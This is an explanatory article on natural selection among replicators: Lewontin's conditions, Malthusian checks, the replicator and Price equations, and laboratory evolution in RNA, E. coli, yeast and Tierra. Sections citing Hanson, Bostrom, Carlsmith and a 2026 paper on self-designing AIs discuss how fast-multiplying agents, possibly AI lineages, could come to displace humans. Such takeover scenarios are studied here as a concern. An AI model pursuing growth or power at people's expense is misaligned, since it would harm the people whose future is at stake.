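# Natural selection in expanding populations: why the fastest multipliers tend to dominate, and whether central control can prevent it

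## What is a replicator, and what does the claim about fast multipliers say?

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself and whose own features affect how many copies it makes. Genes are the standard example, but bacteria and chain letters also qualify. When several kinds of replicator grow side by side, the kind that multiplies fastest makup a growing share of the total, just as a savings account with a higher interest rate comes to hold most of a saver's money. Since the 1990s, a few economists and philosophers have argued from this that, given enough time, whatever multiplies fastest could come to control the world, whether or not anyone wanted that, unless something holds it back.

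### Replicators and carriers

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). His account begins before there were any organisms, with a molecule in the early oceans that happened to serve as a template for more molecules like itself. Copying errors produced several varieties, and some became more common than others. Dawkins names three properties that determine which ones do. The first is longevity, because a molecule that lasts longer has more time to produce copies. The second is fecundity, the speed of copying. In Dawkins's example, a type that copies itself every hour will soon far outnumber a type that copies itself every week, even if the slow type lasts much longer. The third is copying fidelity, because a type that copies itself fast but inaccurately fills the water with molecules that no longer belong to its type.

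Longevity and fecundity together determine the multiplication rate, which is a type's births or copies minus its deaths, per unit of time. Biologists who study growing populations call this rate fitness. Fidelity determines whether copies have the same rate as the original. A variant is one heritable type within a population of replicators, so Dawkins's hourly copier is a variant with a high multiplication rate.

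Genes now sit in cells, which make up bodies that the genes have helped to build. Dawkins called these bodies "survival machines" and later "vehicles". The philosopher David Hull preferred "interactor", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains as something that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, causing some replicators to leave more copies than others. "Carrier" here covers all of these terms. A Pacific salmon, for example, is a carrier that swims upriver, spawns once and dies. Its body is never copied and decays within weeks, but the genes that went into the eggs may be in a great many fish a century later. Spawning helped those genes multiply, though it was not, in any ordinary sense, good for the salmon.

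Dawkins defines the "selfish" in his title by effects on survival, not by motives, which genes don't have. A selfish gene is one that became common because its effects, whatever they were, led to more copies of it than of the alternatives. When biologists write that one gene "competes" with another or "wins", they are describing changes in their relative numbers of copies.

### Lewontin's three conditions

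Dawkins's story is about molecules, but its logic does not depend on them, and the geneticist Richard Lewontin had shown why six years earlier. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation). The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction). Offspring resemble their parents in this respect, so parents who contribute a lot to future generations tend to have offspring who do too (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will change. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's version perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

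On a lawn that is mowed every Saturday, some dandelions flower on tall stalks and others close to the ground, and seedlings resemble their parent in height. The mower cuts off the tall flowers before they set seed but passes over the low ones, so after enough summers nearly all the dandelions are low. This shift depends on three conditions. If every plant had started at the same height, there would have been no difference for mowing to act on. If height depended on the soil where a seed landed and not on its parent, the low plants would still leave more seedlings, but each new crop would have the same proportions of tall and low plants as before. And if the owner stopped mowing, and tall and low plants then set seed equally well, the lawn would stay as mixed as it was.

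So removing any one of the three stops the process. Lewontin wrote in 1985, in a passage quoted in Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, that the conditions are "necessary as well as sufficient". Not everyone accepts that they are necessary. In *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) simulated two types of unit that never reproduce. The surroundings produced both types at random, and an extinction wiped out every unit at regular intervals. But while a unit existed, it altered its surroundings in a way that made more units of its own type likelier later on. The type that did this more became more common, even though the model had no parents or offspring. The result may bear on the origin of life, and it suggests that past success must persist somehow, but that inheritance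 from a parent is only one way for this to happen. Lewontin's version is still the right one to use for things that copy themselves, which are the subject of the claim about fast multipliers.

The easiest condition to overlook is that offspring must inherit the multiplication rate, or at least whatever produces it. A family that is large because it farms good land will not keep outgrowing its neighbours if the children move to poor land. Plenty of fast growth is not inherited, so it does not lead to the fast growers becoming dominant.

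Lewontin also points out that the principles don't specify a mechanism of inheritance. Offspring could resemble their parents because of genes, other material in the cell, or culture. The principles don't specify what reproduces either, and Lewontin applies them to molecules, cells and whole populations. Later writers rely on this generality when they extend the argument to software or to colonies in space.

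The principles also don't require scarcity, which is more surprising, because an essay on overpopulation led Darwin to the idea of natural selection. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria growing in more nutrient broth than they can use. Neither strain takes anything from the other, but natural selection still occurs if they divide at different speeds.

### Malthus and the idea of a check

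The essay Darwin had read was *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (first published in 1798, fourth edition 1807), by the English clergyman and economist Thomas Robert Malthus. It begins with Benjamin Franklin's observation that if the earth were empty of other plants, a single kind, such as fennel, might gradually cover it. Fennel has not done so because plants crowd one another and run out of room and nourishment. Malthus thought the same held for people. He estimated that an unchecked human population doubles every twenty-five years, while food, even in the most favourable circumstances, increases only by a fixed amount in the same period. If both start at 1 and food gains 1 every twenty-five years, the population would be 16 and the food 5 after a century, and 256 and 9 after two centuries.

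No population ever reaches 256 on food for 9, because something holds it down first. Malthus calls anything that does this a check. A preventive check reduces births, as when a couple put off marrying because they doubt they could feed a family. A positive check causes earlier deaths, and Malthus's list includes unwholesome occupations, severe labour, large towns, epidemics, war and famine. When one kind of check is strong, the other can be weak. For example, a country with few early deaths and no room to grow must have few births. In Malthus's account, lack of food is the ultimate check, but it is the immediate one only in an actual famine. Malthus imagines a country where food that used to support eleven million people must now support eleven and a half million. Wages fall, the price of food rises, and people put off marriage. Labour is now cheap, so farmers hire more of it and break new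 ground, until food catches up and the cycle begins again. The population hovers near the subsistence limit, the state in which resources per head only just allow people to replace themselves.

As a forecast, this did badly. Living standards have risen for two hundred years, mostly without anyone controlling population. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that economies have grown faster than populations because human beings reproduce slowly and, especially in rich countries, want far fewer children than they could support. Both could change. If technology and society stood still, Bostrom expects that people would evolve a stronger wish for offspring, or an aversion to birth control, since those who had either would leave more descendants. Lewontin's conditions therefore apply to Malthus's preventive check. If the disposition to limit reproduction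 is heritable, it becomes rarer because people who have it leave fewer descendants.

Malthus's arithmetic still holds, even though his forecast failed. A population that keeps doubling will outgrow any supply that increases by equal steps, however large the steps. Sooner or later births fall or deaths rise. In a population of several variants, Malthus's argument does not settle which variants will have fewer births or more deaths, and this strongly affects which ones come to dominate.

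### Three claims in one

The idea that fast multipliers will inherit the future runs together three claims of very different strength:

1. The faster variant's share of the population rises.
2. The faster variant eventually displaces the slower ones.
3. Only central control can prevent this.

The claim about shares is close to a theorem. Suppose one of Lewontin's strains divides every hour and the other every two hours, and they start in equal numbers. After ten hours, the fast strain has grown 1,024-fold and the slow strain 32-fold. The slow strain has fallen from half of the population to about 3%, even though nothing has harmed it and it has more members than ever. If this continues, the fast strain's share approaches 100%, which is all "takeover" means. The result depends on the difference in rates lasting, and it may not last if, for instance, conditions change or the fast variant does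 well only while it is rare.

Displacement is a stronger outcome, in which the slower variants shrink in absolute number or lose what they already hold. Unequal growth alone does not produce it. It also requires something like a shared supply that runs out, or a fast variant that can seize what the slow one has. Bostrom makes the same distinction. Agents who still have conscious experience and hobbies might lose their resources to more single-minded competitors and die out. Or they might carry on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as an ever smaller fraction of a world that mostly belongs to others. Bostrom doubts that they could defend their property forever, and holds that the outcome would be a disaster even if they could, because the competitors would use up resources that might have gone to something better. This last claim is a value judgement, which a reader can reject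 without disputing the biology. Someone who only wants people like us to have a secure place in the universe would accept a shrinking share but not displacement.

The claim about central control is about politics and strategy, so a growth curve can't establish it. Bostrom defends a version of it, arguing that only a "singleton" could rein in evolution. This is his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which need not be a world government. Guive Assadi, who also takes the danger seriously, allows for more possibilities in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* A world government could stop competitive pressures, but in principle so could strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders that let a local community ignore what its neighbours were doing.

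### Who makes the claim, and why it worries them

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument about space settlement in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He argued that without enforceable property rights in unclaimed territory, the settlers at the leading edge would tend to be those whose strategies kept up the highest average speed, because everyone else would fall behind. Bostrom (2004) generalized the argument. More recent work applies it to AI systems that design their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) traces that concern to Hendrycks (2023), Friederich (2024), and Boudry and Friederich (2025). The paper also notes that, unlike in biology, humans will decide, at least at first, which AI systems get computing power and so which lineages grow.

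These writers worry that what multiplies fastest may not be worth having. Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, named after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, that evolution can be trusted to continue in the same direction because it has so far led to minds, language and rising prosperity. He points out that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that a good result. Play, leisure and perhaps consciousness spread because they helped our ancestors, or at least did not get in the way. If they begin to slow growth, variants without them will multiply faster. Bostrom does not predict that this will happen, but he sees no good reason to be confident that it won't.

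In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that competition rewards power, which is "famously, unfortunately, not the same as goodness". His hardest case is that of "locusts", hypothetical agents that value only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible, so they never have to hold anything back for another purpose.

Writers disagree about how bad a world populated by the winners of this competition would be. Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, but adds that such a future could still turn out to be worth choosing. Carlsmith thinks unrestrained competition could well be terrible, but also suspects that the usual picture of mindless grey goo underrates the winners, which would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit each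 other. Perhaps any mind capable of this is conscious, but nobody knows.

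## How quickly does a faster variant take over?

The time a faster variant needs to take over depends mostly on the difference between the two multiplication rates. For a given difference, the absolute rates don't affect the timing, and how rare the faster variant is at the start matters less than one might expect.

### The ratio of two exponentials

A variant with a constant multiplication rate grows exponentially. If variant 1 starts with n₁(0) members and has the rate r₁, then after t years it has

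n₁(t) = n₁(0) × exp(r₁t)

members, where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Variant 2 follows the same formula with its own rate, r₂. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio between them:

n₁(t) / n₂(t) = [n₁(0) / n₂(0)] × exp((r₁ − r₂)t)

The ratio's growth rate depends only on the difference between the two rates. If r₁ is larger, the ratio grows without limit and variant 1's share approaches 100%. This result does not depend on fighting or scarcity.

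If 1 member in 1,000 of a population of one million belongs to a variant that grows 3% a year, and the rest grow 2% a year, the faster variant takes about 691 years to equal the rest in number. The ratio of faster to slower starts at 1 to 999 and grows as exp(0.01t), where t is the time in years, so the two are equal after ln(999)/0.01 years, where ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of exp. If growth compounds once a year instead of continuously, it takes about 708 years. Over the 691 years, the slower type also grows about a millionfold, so someone who counted only its members would not see that its share of the population was falling.

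Rarity delays a takeover surprisingly little, because the wait grows with the logarithm of how rare the fast variant is at the start. If it had started at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, it would have needed about 1,382 years to draw level, only twice as long. Halving the gap between the growth rates also doubles the wait. Only the gap matters, so rates of 13% and 12% would give 691 years again.

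For much of this time, the fast variant's share changes slowly. In the first year it rises by about a thousandth of a percentage point. When the variant makes up half the population, its share rises by a quarter of a percentage point a year, 250 times as fast. It takes 460 years to go from 0.1% to about 9%, and another 460 to reach about 91%.

### The replicator equation

When there are many variants, it is easier to compare each one with the average than with every other variant. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, worked out how to do this for animals that use different strategies in contests. They assumed that each individual keeps one strategy for life and passes it to its offspring.

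Let xᵢ be the share of variant i, and let r̄ be the average rate in the population, with each variant counted according to its share. The population as a whole then grows at the rate r̄. A variant's share is its own number divided by the total, and a fraction grows at the rate of its top minus the rate of its bottom. So the share changes at the speed

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

In the replicator equation, a variant's share of the population grows at the variant's own growth rate minus the population average, so variants that grow faster than average gain share from those that grow slower.

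The average growth rate rises as the fast variant spreads. In the example, it starts at 2.001%, and the fast variant's share grows by about 1% of itself each year. When the two variants are equally common, the average is 2.5%, so the fast share grows by 0.5% of itself a year and the slow share shrinks by 0.5%, even though the slow variant's numbers are still growing at 2%. As the fast variant's share approaches 100%, the average approaches 3%, and the fast variant's advantage over the average shrinks toward zero.

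A rising average can also reverse a variant's gains. Suppose a few members of the population grow at 4%. The 3% variant still gains share at first, perhaps for centuries, but begins to lose it once the average passes 3%. A long rise in a variant's share is therefore weak evidence that it will eventually dominate.

A check on population that affects everyone alike doesn't slow a takeover, because it lowers the average growth rate by as much as it lowers each variant's. For example, a disease that killed an extra 2% of both variants each year would stop the slow variant's growth and cut the fast variant's to 1%, but the fast variant would still catch up with the slow one after 691 years.

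### When the total cannot grow

By year 691 the original million has become about two trillion. In any real place, one of Malthus's checks would have held the population down long before then. Suppose instead that the total stays at one million because crowding lowers both variants' growth rates by the same amount. The average growth rate is then zero, so a variant that grows more slowly than average shrinks in number as well as in share.

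| Year | Fast variant's share | Slow variant's numbers, unlimited growth | Slow variant's numbers, total fixed at one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 999,000 | 999,000 |
| 691 | 50% | about 1 trillion | 500,000 |
| 1,150 | 99% | about 10 quadrillion | 10,000 |
| 1,381 | 99.9% | about 1 quintillion | 1,000 |

The shares are identical in both cases, but with a fixed total, the slow variant is down to its last member by about year 2,070.

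The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, made the same point with an imaginary savings bank that pays one depositor 2% interest and another 2.01%. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, split in proportion to their balances. Although the confiscations favor neither depositor, the one with the higher rate ends up with all the money. If they start with equal balances, this takes more than 5,000 confiscations and a little under 200,000 years, which is not long for a species.

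Hardin's principle applies to two populations that do not interbreed, live in the same territory, and "do the same thing", which means making their living in precisely the same way. Under these conditions, any difference in how fast they multiply, however small, eventually leads to the extinction of the slower one. Hardin admits that the principle is hard to test, because when two similar species do coexist, an ecologist who believes in it will conclude that they must differ in some unnoticed way and look for the difference. The principle is best read as a statement about what follows if two populations depend on the same limited supply.

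You can't tell from a change in shares whether the type losing share is shrinking in number. *The stagnation paradox* (Kokko, 2021) gives an example in which an ancestral type and an evolved type start with a million members each. The ancestral type might double to 2 million while the evolved type grows to 3.4 million, or stay at 1 million while the evolved type grows to 1.7 million. Or the total might stay at 2 million, with the ancestral type falling to 740,740 and the evolved type rising to 1,259,260. In all three cases, the evolved type's share rises from 50% to about 63%.

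Only the last case involves displacement. The other two lead to takeover alone, the milder of the two senses in which Bostrom says a species can be "outcompeted". Bostrom adds that a group whose share shrinks can still end up with more. Robots that owned property but had no feelings would reduce the fraction of resources held by beings whose lives have value, but those beings would still have more than before if the robots enlarged the total enough. For example, a tenth of an economy that has grown a hundredfold is ten times the size of the original economy. Once the total stops growing, however, every gain in one variant's share comes out of another's holdings.

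### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The replicator equation tracks each variant's share of the population. Someone worried about the future may care more about the average of some trait, such as how much time members of the population spend at play. George Price found a general formula for how the average of any such trait changes from one generation to the next.

Call the feature z. Let f be the number of offspring that a member leaves, and let a bar over a letter mean the population average. In the discrete form used in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the Price equation is

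change in z̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ x*ᵢ(z′ᵢ − zᵢ)

The first term is the selection term. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive if members with more of the feature tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The second term, the mutation term, covers differences between parents and offspring. In it, z′ᵢ is the average of the feature among the offspring of variant i, and x*ᵢ is the fraction of the new generation whose parents are of that variant. The mutation term is zero if offspring are exactly like their parents.

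Suppose half of a population are drudges, who never play and leave three offspring each. The other half are idlers, who play four hours a day and leave one. All the parents then die. Average play is two hours, so drudges play two hours less than average and idlers two hours more. The average number of offspring is also two, so drudges leave 1.5 times the average and idlers 0.5 times, which are deviations of +0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying each type's two deviations gives −1 in both cases, so the covariance is −1. Average play should therefore fall by an hour. It does fall to one hour, because three quarters of the new generation are drudges.

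Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection (1930) concerns the case in which the feature is fitness itself, here the number of offspring. If there is no mutation, the Price equation reduces to

change in f̄ = Var(f)/f̄

Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Drudges and idlers are both 1 away from the mean of 2, so the variance is 1 and mean fitness rises by 1/2, to 2.5. In the next generation it rises to 2.8. Because a variance can't be negative, mean fitness never falls, and it stops rising only when no variation is left and everyone is a drudge with three offspring. Selection of this kind makes the best existing variant more common but does not produce a better one.

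A takeover by fast multipliers need not make the population as a whole grow faster. As Kokko points out, nobody believes that sharks and ginkgoes multiplied slowly in the Triassic and have been speeding up ever since. The theorem concerns only the gain that selection produces under existing conditions, and those conditions include the competitors. As better competitors spread, conditions worsen for everyone. In the population fixed at one million, the fast variant gains ground while it has slow rivals to replace. When the rivals are gone, each member leaves one replacement on average, just as members of the old population did.

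### When copies differ from their parents

Now suppose that a third of the drudges' offspring are idlers, while idlers' offspring are always idlers. The selection term for play is still −1. But three quarters of the new generation have drudges for parents, and they play for an average of an hour and twenty minutes, although their parents never played. Three quarters of that increase is one hour, so the mutation term is +1 and cancels the selection term. For fitness, selection adds 0.5 and mutation removes 0.5. The population therefore stays half drudges and half idlers indefinitely, even though drudges leave three times as many offspring.

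If more of the copies are faulty, the drudges disappear. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) analyses a model of this kind in which the population expands forever in unlimited space. A type's success in the model depends on its number of offspring multiplied by the fraction that are true to type. A drudge leaves three offspring, so if two thirds are faulty it leaves one true copy, the same as an idler. If more than two thirds are faulty, the idlers outgrow the drudges. Biologists call one version of this outcome "survival of the flattest", because a type whose mutants remain nearly as fit as itself can beat a fitter type whose mutants do badly.

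This is consistent with the first derivation, because a variant's multiplication rate measures the growth of that variant alone, and offspring of another type don't count towards it. A variant can therefore produce offspring fastest without multiplying fastest. Anyone arguing that the most prolific variants will dominate has to show that they also breed true.

The Price equation cannot supply that evidence. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that it is an identity, which rearranges definitions and so does not predict what any population will do. Critics have compared it to a footballer who says the team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that this is vital information for a child learning the game. Similarly, the equation shows which facts about future conditions a pessimist needs to establish, namely that what we value will be correlated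 with having fewer offspring and that the mutation term will not make up the loss.

### If the advantage does not last

The figure of 691 years also assumes constant growth rates. The rates can vary a good deal without changing which variant takes over, because the ratio between the populations depends on the accumulated difference in growth rates. A variant that grows two percentage points faster than its rival in good decades and one point slower in equally frequent bad decades still takes over, but if it grew only one point faster in the good decades, it would make no lasting gain.

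A faster variant may never take over if its lead shrinks quickly. Suppose the 3% variant's advantage halves every century, perhaps because the others pick up its methods. It still grows faster than they do every year, but its total gain on them is limited, and its share never rises above about 0.42%.

Crowding can reverse which variant wins. Suppose one variant leaves two offspring at age 20 and then dies, and another leaves three at age 40. In 40 years the early breeders multiply fourfold and the late breeders threefold, so early breeders take over an expanding population. Now suppose the population has filled its territory, and crowding cuts everyone's expected number of surviving offspring by the same proportion. If late breeders just replace themselves, they are losing two of every three offspring. With the same proportional loss, early breeders leave only two thirds of a surviving offspring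 each, so they die out. Kokko credits Mylius and Diekmann with the general result that the right measure of fitness depends on what limits the population.

Chance also matters when numbers are small. The formulas treat growth as smooth, but an accident may wipe out a new variant with one member before it breeds, however high its growth rate. A variant with a thousand members, as in the example, is fairly safe from this.

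### If success depends on how common a type is

So far, we have assumed that a variant's rate doesn't depend on its own share, but often it does. A few thieves among many farmers may do very well, but as thieves multiply, there is less to steal per thief. If the two ways of life become equally rewarding when thieves make up a tenth of the population, their share rises to a tenth and stops there. The replicator equation still holds, but rᵢ now changes with the shares, which biologists call frequency dependence.

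With three types, there may be no winner. Suppose a population consists of rocks, papers and scissors, and each type's rate equals the share of the type it beats minus the share of the type that beats it. If 50% are rocks, 30% papers and 20% scissors, then papers have a rate of +0.3, rocks −0.1 and scissors −0.2. Papers are multiplying fastest, but as they spread, scissors have more papers to beat and their rate turns positive. The spread of scissors then helps rocks, and the spread of rocks helps papers again, so the type that multiplies fastest changes over time.

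All three rates are zero when each type has a third of the population. Away from that point, the outcome depends on how the gain from a win compares with the penalty for a loss, as *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) describes. If the two are equal in size, the shares circle the balance point forever. If the gain is larger, the shares spiral inwards and settle at a third each. If the penalty is larger, they spiral outwards, and each type in turn comes close to making up the whole population.

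Such cycles exist in nature. Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive, blue males cooperate, and yellow males sneak matings. Orange males defeat blue ones, blue males defeat yellow ones, and yellow males defeat orange ones. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* confirms this basic rock-paper-scissors pattern with records of one wild population from 1990 to 2013 and with experimental populations.

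A cycle does not reliably prevent takeover, though. In a finite population, chance tends to make the types' shares more unequal even when wins and losses balance, and a type that reaches zero does not come back. If scissors die out, nothing beats paper, and it replaces rock. Whether all three survive can depend on how far they travel. *Multi-strategy evolutionary games* describes an experiment with three types of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that beat one another in a circle. All three persisted when they interacted only with near neighbours, but one took over when they dispersed and interacted over longer distances.

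## What happens when replicators compete in the laboratory?

Molecules, microbes and self-copying programs can go through thousands of generations in a laboratory, under conditions an experimenter can choose and repeat. This makes them the most direct test of the mathematics. Faster variants usually take over, but slower ones sometimes survive alongside them or win.

### RNA that only had to multiply

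The virus Qβ infects bacteria. It carries its genes in RNA, which an enzyme called a replicase copies. Inside a bacterium, the RNA must attract the replicase and also carry the genes for the replicase and for the virus's protein coat. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An extracellular Darwinian experiment with a self-duplicating nucleic acid molecule*, removed the need for these genes by supplying the replicase ready-made, together with the building blocks of RNA. They wanted to know what would happen if the only demand on the molecules was "the Biblical injunction, multiply", as fast as possible.

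They let the virus's RNA multiply in a test tube for 20 minutes, moved about a twelfth of the mixture into a tube of fresh ingredients, and repeated this for a total of 74 transfers. They cut the time between transfers in steps, from 20 minutes to 5, so that the molecules that finished copying soonest contributed most to the next tube.

After the fourth transfer, the tubes stopped producing RNA that could infect bacteria. By the ninth transfer, the researchers found no molecules of the original size. By the 74th, the molecules had lost 83% of their length, including all three of the virus's genes, according to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*. They kept the stretch that the replicase recognises, because a molecule without it would have left no copies, however short it was.

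The final molecules produced RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight as the original ones. Since each weighed only 17% as much, the number of molecules grew about 15 times as fast. Their shorter length alone would explain only a sixfold increase. Mills and colleagues suggest that the molecules had also come to interact more efficiently with the enzyme.

This is probably the starkest laboratory example of what Bostrom fears. The RNA lost everything that had made it a virus, because those parts took time to copy and no longer helped it multiply. But *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the RNA did not copy itself. The experimenters provided new enzyme at every transfer, so molecules that had lost the gene for it were at no disadvantage.

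### Bacteria over 80,000 generations

In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Every day since then, apart from some interruptions, researchers have moved 1% of each population into a fresh flask containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, which takes 6.6 doublings, before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples that they can later revive, so they can make bacteria compete against their distant ancestors.

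Researchers measure relative fitness by mixing two strains that form colonies of different colours, counting each colour at the start and again after one or more days, and calculating the ratio of the strains' growth rates. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) found that after 50,000 generations, the bacteria's fitness relative to their ancestor had reached about 1.7. In the time the ancestor takes to double ten times, its descendants double about 17 times and gain on it about 128-fold. Lenski gave simpler figures in NPR's *Bacterial competition in lab shows evolution never stops* (2013), saying that the ancestor doubles in about an hour and the 50,000th generation in about 40 minutes.

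Fitness rose in large steps during the first 2,000 generations and then more and more slowly. This might suggest that it was approaching a ceiling, but Wiser and colleagues got a better fit from a curve that has none:

relative fitness = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

where t is the number of generations. The curve never levels off, but it becomes very flat, and gives only about 2.25 after a million generations.

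In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), Lenski, Wiser and colleagues tested this prediction with more than 1,100 new competitions. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the best curve with a ceiling predicted a further gain of 1.3%, and the curve without one predicted 3.9%. The actual gain averaged 5.1% across nine populations. The researchers left out the other three because the standard test no longer worked on them. One of these had evolved to feed on citrate, an ingredient of the medium that the ancestor cannot use.

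The experiment is still running. Barrick (2025), in *Return of the coli*, reports that the populations resumed growth at 82,000 generations in September 2025, after a move from Texas back to Michigan. In the newest analysis of the fitness data, *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) calculated fitness both per generation and per daily cycle. Fitness rises without a ceiling by both measures, which supports the main result, but the measures rank the populations differently at almost every point in time and identify different populations as the fittest overall.

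A mutation's advantage also changes as it spreads, and a forecast based on a single measured rate would not account for this change. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* re-examined five mutations from early in the experiment that biologists had considered beneficial under all circumstances, and found that the size of the benefit depended on how common the mutation was.

Although the evolved bacteria divide faster, each population still grows a hundredfold between daily transfers, because the experimenters set the dilution. The bacteria just finish growing sooner. After thirty-odd years of selection for speed, they are very good at outcompeting their ancestors for sugar. But Kokko adds that when they grow on their own, they yield fewer cells than the ancestor did, partly because the cells are larger.

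### Does an early lead last?

All of Lenski's bacteria descend from one strain, so they can't show how well initial differences predict the eventual winner. Khristich, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, tested this by mixing about 300 yeast strains, mostly from the wild. They grew the mixture in six media, with 20 separate cultures in each, for up to 720 generations.

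In two of the media, one strain took over all 20 cultures within about 40 generations. In a third, one strain also took over every culture, but more slowly. In each of the other three, three to five strains still made up at least 1% of some culture at the end. Sometimes these strains coexisted in the same culture, and sometimes different strains dominated different cultures.

Every strain that lasted had been among the fittest 5% in its medium at the start. Someone who had measured the initial rates could therefore have ruled out about 285 of the 300 strains, but often could not have predicted which of the other 15 would win. New mutations seem to have decided some of the contests, so the strains' rates were not entirely fixed even over a few hundred generations. In one culture, a strain that had fallen below a thousandth of the population apparently acquired a very useful mutation and became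 more common again.

### Programs that borrow copying code

In Tom Ray's Tierra (1991), the replicators were short computer programs that copied themselves into free memory. Ray wrote the first one, which was 80 instructions long. Tierra gave every program a share of processor time, introduced random errors, and deleted mostly older programs when memory filled up.

Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the instructions for copying, but could find these in a neighbouring program and run them to copy themselves. These parasites could multiply faster than their hosts because they had only about half as much to copy. But a parasite could not copy itself without a host nearby, so as parasites spread and hosts became scarce, the parasites multiplied more slowly, which kept them from taking over. Some hosts then evolved resistance. Later, programs appeared that captured a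 parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves.

Spiegelman's short RNA was a parasite too, because it depended on an enzyme it could no longer encode. Tierra's parasites used up their hosts, but the RNA didn't run out of enzyme because the experimenters kept adding more. Such parasites arise easily. Even when researchers add no RNA to a mixture containing the Qβ enzyme, short molecules that copy rapidly begin to appear within five to ten minutes, as *In vitro characterisation of the MS2 RNA polymerase complex* confirms. A fast replicator that needs a slower one can't replace it completely and go on multiplying. But it can destroy both itself and its host, unless hosts become resistant or something such as a compartment keeps parasites away from them.

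Parasites can also change how their hosts evolve. In Avida, a later program similar to Tierra, researchers introduced parasites that usually took 80% of a host's processor time. Host populations exposed to them became more diverse, and some evolved to perform more complex computations.

### Fast and wasteful against slow and efficient

Yeast can get energy from sugar in two main ways. Fermentation is fast but leaves most of the energy unused, while respiration is slower but gets much more energy from each gram. MacLean and Gudelj (2006) studied competition between a yeast strain that used glucose quickly and wastefully and one that used it slowly and efficiently. The two strains were otherwise genetically alike.

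An invented example shows why this is a conflict between the individual and the group. Suppose a flask holds 1,000 units of sugar. Fast cells divide every hour and use one unit for each new cell, while efficient cells divide every two hours and use a fifth of a unit. Alone in the flask, ten fast cells would produce 1,000 new cells, and ten efficient cells would produce 5,000. If ten of each share the flask, an efficient cell gains nothing by using less sugar, because the fast cells consume what it leaves. The sugar runs out in under seven hours, leaving about 990 fast cells and 100 efficient ones. That total is roughly a fifth of what the efficient strain would have reached alone.

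In the experiments, the outcome depended on how the sugar arrived. When it flowed steadily into a well-stirred vessel, the fast strain drove out the efficient one. When it came in pulses, as when an experimenter periodically moves the culture to fresh medium, the two strains could coexist. MacLean and Gudelj attribute both outcomes to the same trade-off between speed and efficiency, which works through the chemical intermediates that form as a cell breaks down sugar. The cells' spatial arrangement also mattered, because an efficient cell benefits more from saving sugar if its neighbours are also efficient.

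This does not contradict Hardin's principle, because two strains that eat the same sugar can still occupy different niches if one does better when sugar is plentiful and the other when it is scarce. But an observer who knew only that the strains ate the same food and that one grew faster would have predicted exclusion in both cases.

A group may not always do best without its wasteful members. In later yeast experiments on a different form of cheating, mixed populations of cheats and cooperators grew better than cooperators alone. In a model of the system, this happened only if cells used resources inefficiently when they were abundant, cooperators could not judge how much cooperation was needed, and the population's structure gave cooperators more of the resource.

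### When copying is inaccurate

The drudges in the earlier example disappeared once more than two thirds of their offspring were faulty, even though they still had the most offspring. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 that the same thing can happen to molecules, and that long ones are in more danger than short ones because each extra letter is another chance for a copying mistake.

Suppose the copying process gets each letter right with probability q, and a molecule has L letters. Then a fraction q^L of its copies are perfect. Suppose also that the best sequence leaves σ times as many copies as the average of the others. Ignoring the rare mutations that recreate it, the best sequence can persist only if

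σ × q^L > 1

When errors are rare, this means L must be less than about ln(σ)/(1 − q). This limit, called Eigen's error threshold, is about 2,300 letters for one error per thousand letters and a tenfold advantage. At 1,000 letters, 37% of the copies are perfect, so the best sequence leaves 3.7 true copies for each copy that an average rival leaves. At 3,000 letters, only 5% are perfect, so it leaves only 0.5. It still copies fastest, but its descendants become a mix of mutants.

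The maximum length grows only with the logarithm of the advantage, so raising the advantage from tenfold to a hundredfold just doubles it. Halving the error rate also doubles it. Shortening a molecule speeds up copying and leaves fewer letters to get wrong.

Eigen's threshold is calculated as if all mutants were equally bad, so it leaves out "survival of the flattest", in which a slower type wins because its mutants multiply nearly as fast as it does. Biologists picture this as a landscape where height is multiplication rate and similar types lie close together. Most offspring of a type on a high, narrow peak fall off it, while the offspring of a type on a low plateau stay on the plateau.

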